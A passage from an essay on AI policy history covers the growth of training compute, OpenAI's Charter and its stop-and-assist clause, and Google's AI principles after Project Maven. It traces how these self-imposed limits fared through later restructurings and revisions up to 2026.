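In his testimony, Clark had described the universities' problem as a shortage of staff and places, and he made the same complaint about the White House plan in #95. Berkeley received 474 applications for AI doctorates in 2011 and admitted 13 people. In 2018 it received 2,229 and admitted 46. He asked for more funded doctorates, which would help with teaching but would not give universities more computing power. When OpenAI later extended its analysis back to 1959, it suggested more public funding for academic AI research because the computing for some of it was becoming so expensive.

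### Was the trend real, and could it last?

Fifteen hand-picked systems are weak evidence for a law of growth, but errors in the individual estimates have little effect on the doubling time. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right to within a factor of two or three, and a threefold error in the total rise would change the doubling time only to about 3.1 or 3.7 months. A few estimates were rougher. For Google's translation system, they knew only that the production version had needed between 10 and 100 times as much computing as the version whose computing they could calculate, so they multiplied that version's figure by about 32, the geometric mean.

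The choice of systems matters more. Picking the heaviest users of computing power is reasonable for studying the frontier, but readers can learn little from it about AI research in general. OpenAI itself listed important results that needed very little computing power. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

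Carey accepted the trend and asked how long anyone could afford it. Computing power per experiment was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. He supposed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output. Companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. New hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years.

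Carey made a small arithmetic error. He treated 0.97, the number of years a tenfold rise takes, as the number of tenfold rises in a year. With the correction, the companies would reach their limit about three or four months sooner, which if anything strengthens his case.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing hardware technology. Carey called this bold and pointed out that if the growth lasted even 3.5 years, the largest experiment would pass a mid-range estimate of the computing needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. But the estimates he used ran from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, so passing the middle one would not have meant much.

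The trend ended well before training became unaffordable. In 2020 OpenAI reported that training GPT-3, one of the largest models then known, had taken about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. That was only twice the figure for AlphaGo Zero, 31 months earlier, whereas a doubling time of 3.4 months would have made it about 550 times as much. Carey had warned that his dates were upper limits and that growth might slow sooner.

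Later researchers had much more data and found slower growth than OpenAI had. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, several of whom founded the research group Epoch AI, estimated training compute for 123 systems and found that it had doubled about every six months since 2010. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or doubling every five to six months. Its 2025 estimate was about fivefold a year since 2020. Over five years, OpenAI's rate of 11.5-fold a year would multiply computing power by about 200,000, while four- to fivefold growth would multiply it by about 1,000 to 3,000.

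OpenAI had overestimated how fast training compute would keep growing, but it was right that the growth was much faster than Moore's law and that spending drove much of it. Carey was right that the original pace could not last, though cost only slowed the growth. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the most expensive training run would cost about 80 times as much after five years, far more than most universities can pay.

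## Written limits that companies set themselves

A laboratory that needs ever more computing power also needs funders, who may not share its aims. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its charter of 9 April 2018. On 7 June Google published principles for its AI work, with a list of uses it would not pursue. No law required either document, and there was little public policy to build on. In issue #93 Clark quoted a survey by researchers at the Australian National University, who wrote that public policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be said not to exist.

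### The OpenAI Charter

In the Charter, which is about a page long, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It planned to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

OpenAI's commitments come under four headings. Under "Broadly distributed benefits", it promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its main fiduciary duty (a duty to put someone else's interests first) was to humanity. It expected to need substantial resources but promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders. Under "Long-term safety", it promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers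 to use that research. Under "Technical leadership", it said it intended to build advanced systems because it thought policy and safety advocacy alone would give it too little influence. Under "Cooperative orientation", it promised to work with other institutions and to share research that helps society prepare.

Two of these aims are in tension. OpenAI feared a race to build AGI but planned to stay at the front of the field, which gives other laboratories a reason to hurry.

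The last heading also covers publishing. OpenAI was then publishing most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this. That was a clear change of tone from its launch in December 2015, when its co-founder Sam Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. It was not a complete reversal, because Andrej Karpathy, one of its first researchers, had said soon after the launch that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything. In January 2016 another co-founder, Greg Brockman, said that only the mission was fixed and everything else was a tactic.

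OpenAI did publish less. It held back GPT-2 in 2019, and its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training compute. The report gave both competition and safety as reasons, although the Charter mentions only safety and security as reasons to publish less.

### The promise to stop competing

The Charter's best-known commitment is the stop-and-assist clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A developer with a rival close behind has a reason to skip safety tests, but it can take more time if the rival has promised to help.

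OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gave only an example of what might trigger the promise: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether a rival had reached that point. Someone who gave the rival a 30% chance each year would put its chance over two years at 51%, which meets the condition, while someone who said 25% would get 44%, which does not. OpenAI would also have to decide whether the rival was safety-conscious, and it would have a strong financial interest in the answer.

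The clause would not help if the leading developer were reckless, because OpenAI promised to assist only careful ones. It also binds only OpenAI, so a leading developer with three close rivals would gain little time if OpenAI dropped out.

### How people received the Charter

Clark gave the Charter one line in #90, a week after it came out: "A charter that describes the principles OpenAI will use to execute on its mission." He put it in the section for his employer's news and added no comment. His conflict of interest may explain this, though he was often brief about OpenAI's work.

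Other people wrote more about OpenAI's Charter. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley who had just started a newsletter on AI safety, was "very excited by this charter". He quoted the stop-and-assist clause and saw it as a good sign that the important developers might cooperate and avoid a race. A reader on an online forum called the Charter "pretty encouraging", because OpenAI's goals had seemed dubious or confusing a few years earlier, but did not know whether OpenAI could stick to its principles.

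### Google and Project Maven

Google wrote its principles under pressure from its staff. The Defense Department had set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Software that recognised vehicles and other objects could pick out the footage worth watching. On 6 March 2018 Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported that Google was supplying some of this software. Google replied that the system only flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive" uses.

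In early April the New York Times published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed by more than 3,100 employees. They wrote that Google should not be "in the business of war", and they wanted Pichai to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They argued that Google could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to a customer, and that the work would damage the company's reputation and make recruiting harder.

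In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. More than 90 academics published a letter of support, asking Google to leave the project and back a treaty against autonomous weapons. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. She had earlier told them it was worth only $9 million, but according to internal emails that Gizmodo obtained, Google had hoped the work would grow to as much as $250 million a year.

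Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told the New York Times that such a clash was inevitable because many technology workers were wary of how governments use their inventions. His book *Army of None* (2018) contains much of the case against the protesters. Scharre defined an autonomous weapon as one that can, on its own, search for a target, decide to attack it and carry out the attack. Maven did part of the searching and left the rest to people. He also pointed out that precision-guided weapons had let armed forces hit targets without destroying the cities around them. Software that helps an analyst tell a civilian from a fighter could save lives in the same way.

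This is a good reply to anyone who thought Google was building a killer robot, but the employees' letter did not depend on that claim. The employees worried that Google would have no control over how the military later used the software. Better analysis could lead to more strikes even if it made each one more accurate.

### The uses that Google ruled out

Google published its principles six days after Greene's announcement. Seven are general aims, such as being socially beneficial, avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. The four exclusions are more specific. Google would not pursue:

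- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so;
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

In #98 Clark printed both lists but shortened the first exclusion. He left out that Google allows work that carries a material risk of harm if it believes the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. He also left out Google's statement that it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. His readers therefore saw a stricter policy than the one Google had adopted.

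It is unclear whether the principles would have ruled out Maven. The project's main purpose was to analyse video, and whether that "directly" helps to injure people depends on how many steps separate the analysis from a missile strike. There are also no agreed international norms for filming another country from a drone. The employees had asked for a ban on all warfare technology, but Google adopted a narrower one that it would interpret itself.

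### What the newsletter's readers learned, and when

*Import AI* left out most of this dispute. Issue #84, which came out just before Gizmodo's first report, described a similar Pentagon project at length. Military researchers had released xView, a collection of satellite images with a million labelled objects, and offered $100,000 in prizes for software that could recognise them. Clark expected such software to help with natural disasters and help armed forces "plan and act accordingly".

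Clark did not mention Maven in March or April, though he covered related subjects. In #86 he reported a survey of more than 100,000 software developers. When asked who was responsible for considering the consequences of AI, 47.8% chose the people who create it and 27.9% chose a government or other regulator. That helps to explain why so many Google engineers thought the contract concerned them. In #88 he quoted the inventors of a popular object detector, who joked bitterly that the military was one of the main funders of their field. In the same issue he predicted that armed forces would use AI mostly for defence for the time being, because offensive AI was still "too crude and brittle and unpredictable". In #92, weeks after the employees' letter, he praised Google's co-founder Sergey Brin for discussing AI safety in an annual letter to investors, but did not mention the protest.

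Import AI first mentioned Maven in late May, when van der Merwe discussed police use of Amazon's Rekognition in the policy section of #96. The software could pick out up to 100 people in one image and track them in real time. The American Civil Liberties Union feared that police would use it to record who attended protests, or that immigration officers would use it to monitor new arrivals continuously. Van der Merwe expected governments to depend increasingly on AI companies whose "implicit ideological stances" differed from those of their customers, and referred readers in brackets to Google and Maven.

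The companies' responses depended heavily on who objected. Google faced a revolt by employees it could not easily replace. Amazon's first critics were mostly outsiders, and it kept selling Rekognition, saying that customers had to obey the law. It stopped offering the software to police only in June 2020, during nationwide protests against police violence. Amazon announced a one-year pause and extended it indefinitely in 2021, but it had never had a list of forbidden uses like Google's.

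In #97 van der Merwe reported that Google would not renew the contract. He thought military uses might prove to be among the easier ethical problems for the industry, presumably because they are easy to recognise. Clark added in an aside that the Defense Department would now see Google as partisan. In #98 an item outside van der Merwe's section covered the principles. Clark singled out the exclusions because listed companies seldom restrict themselves so suddenly, but he did not ask who would enforce them.

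### Who would enforce the pledges?

| | OpenAI Charter | Google's AI principles |
|---|---|---|
| What does it promise? | AGI that benefits everyone, and help for a careful rival that is about to build it first | Seven general aims and four excluded kinds of work |
| What would trigger it? | A rival's good chance of success, for example above 50% within two years | A product or contract that falls under an exclusion |
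| Who judges? | OpenAI | Google |
| What does a breach cost? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

Google's pledge was easier for outsiders to check, because reporters can find contracts but nobody can look up the chance that a rival will build AGI within two years. The two pledges are still alike in the lower half of the table. The public seems to have cared about penalties at least as much as principles. When a British survey in #97 asked what would increase people's support for automated decisions, a third chose penalties for companies that fail to monitor their systems, while 24% chose a set of common principles.

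The limits carried no penalties, so enforcement fell mainly to employees, who could embarrass the company or leave. That worked in 2018 because AI engineers were scarce, but it worked less well in April 2024, when Google staff held sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and, according to the protesters, fired about 50 people.

### Google drops its exclusions

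For some years the principles seemed to affect what Google sold. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so it might not have won anyway. In 2019 Google appointed a council of external advisers on AI, but dissolved it less than two weeks later after staff and others objected to some of the members.

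On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four exclusions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. The new principles still refer to international law and human rights and commit Google to human oversight, but they do not explicitly rule out weapons or surveillance. Google had the right to make the change, since it had written the rules and had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach over time. Anyone who had relied on the exclusions, including staff who had joined or stayed because of them, could object only by leaving.

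Project Maven continued without Google. The employees' protest changed who did the work but probably did little to slow it. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main software supplier, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Maven's software had begun by sorting video, but in 2024 Bloomberg reported that American forces had used it to help find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. The employees had feared this kind of use, though people still chose whether to strike.

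A company can also lose business by keeping a limit. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its models (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agents to stop using its assistant, Claude. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Clark's 2018 worry about Google had come true for Anthropic, which he later co-founded.

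### The Charter after 2018

OpenAI at first gave its Charter more force. When it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it had investors and employees sign agreements that the duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The non-profit parent's board, which controlled the company, dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that could not remove its chief executive would have struggled to make the company stop competing under the stop-and-assist clause, although the dispute was not about that clause.

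Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's original plan for its 2025 restructuring, found that the clause would have lapsed by default under an earlier proposal but survived in the final one, along with the rest of the Charter. The campaign put the non-profit's share of the company at 26%, or $130 billion, so the non-profit would now have a great deal to lose if OpenAI stepped aside.

The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that an investigation of about a year and a half had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety and use its charitable assets for their intended purpose. But Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies how organisations are held to account, told Fortune (2026) that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard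 to hold their boards accountable for it. OpenAI's mission statement for 2016 and 2017 had included the aim of helping the world to build safe AI, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

In April 2026 Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles*: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He wrote that OpenAI expected it would sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That is wider than the stop-and-assist clause, because it could apply whoever is ahead, but it is an expectation, not a promise. Desmarais noted that the document does not mention stepping aside for another project. Altman also called OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", and promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change.

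He did not say whether the Charter still applied. It was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, when OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five newer principles guide its work. The stop-and-assist clause is therefore still published, but OpenAI no longer includes it when summarising its commitments.

In OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that all laboratories would agree on the limits together and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. They would first have to agree on how to measure capability, because with a measure as vague as the Charter's trigger, each could claim to be within the limit.

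The Charter's main weakness as a business proposition is that OpenAI would have to stop while its other rivals carried on. A shared limit would remove that weakness, but OpenAI would then depend on those rivals to agree to the limit and keep to it.
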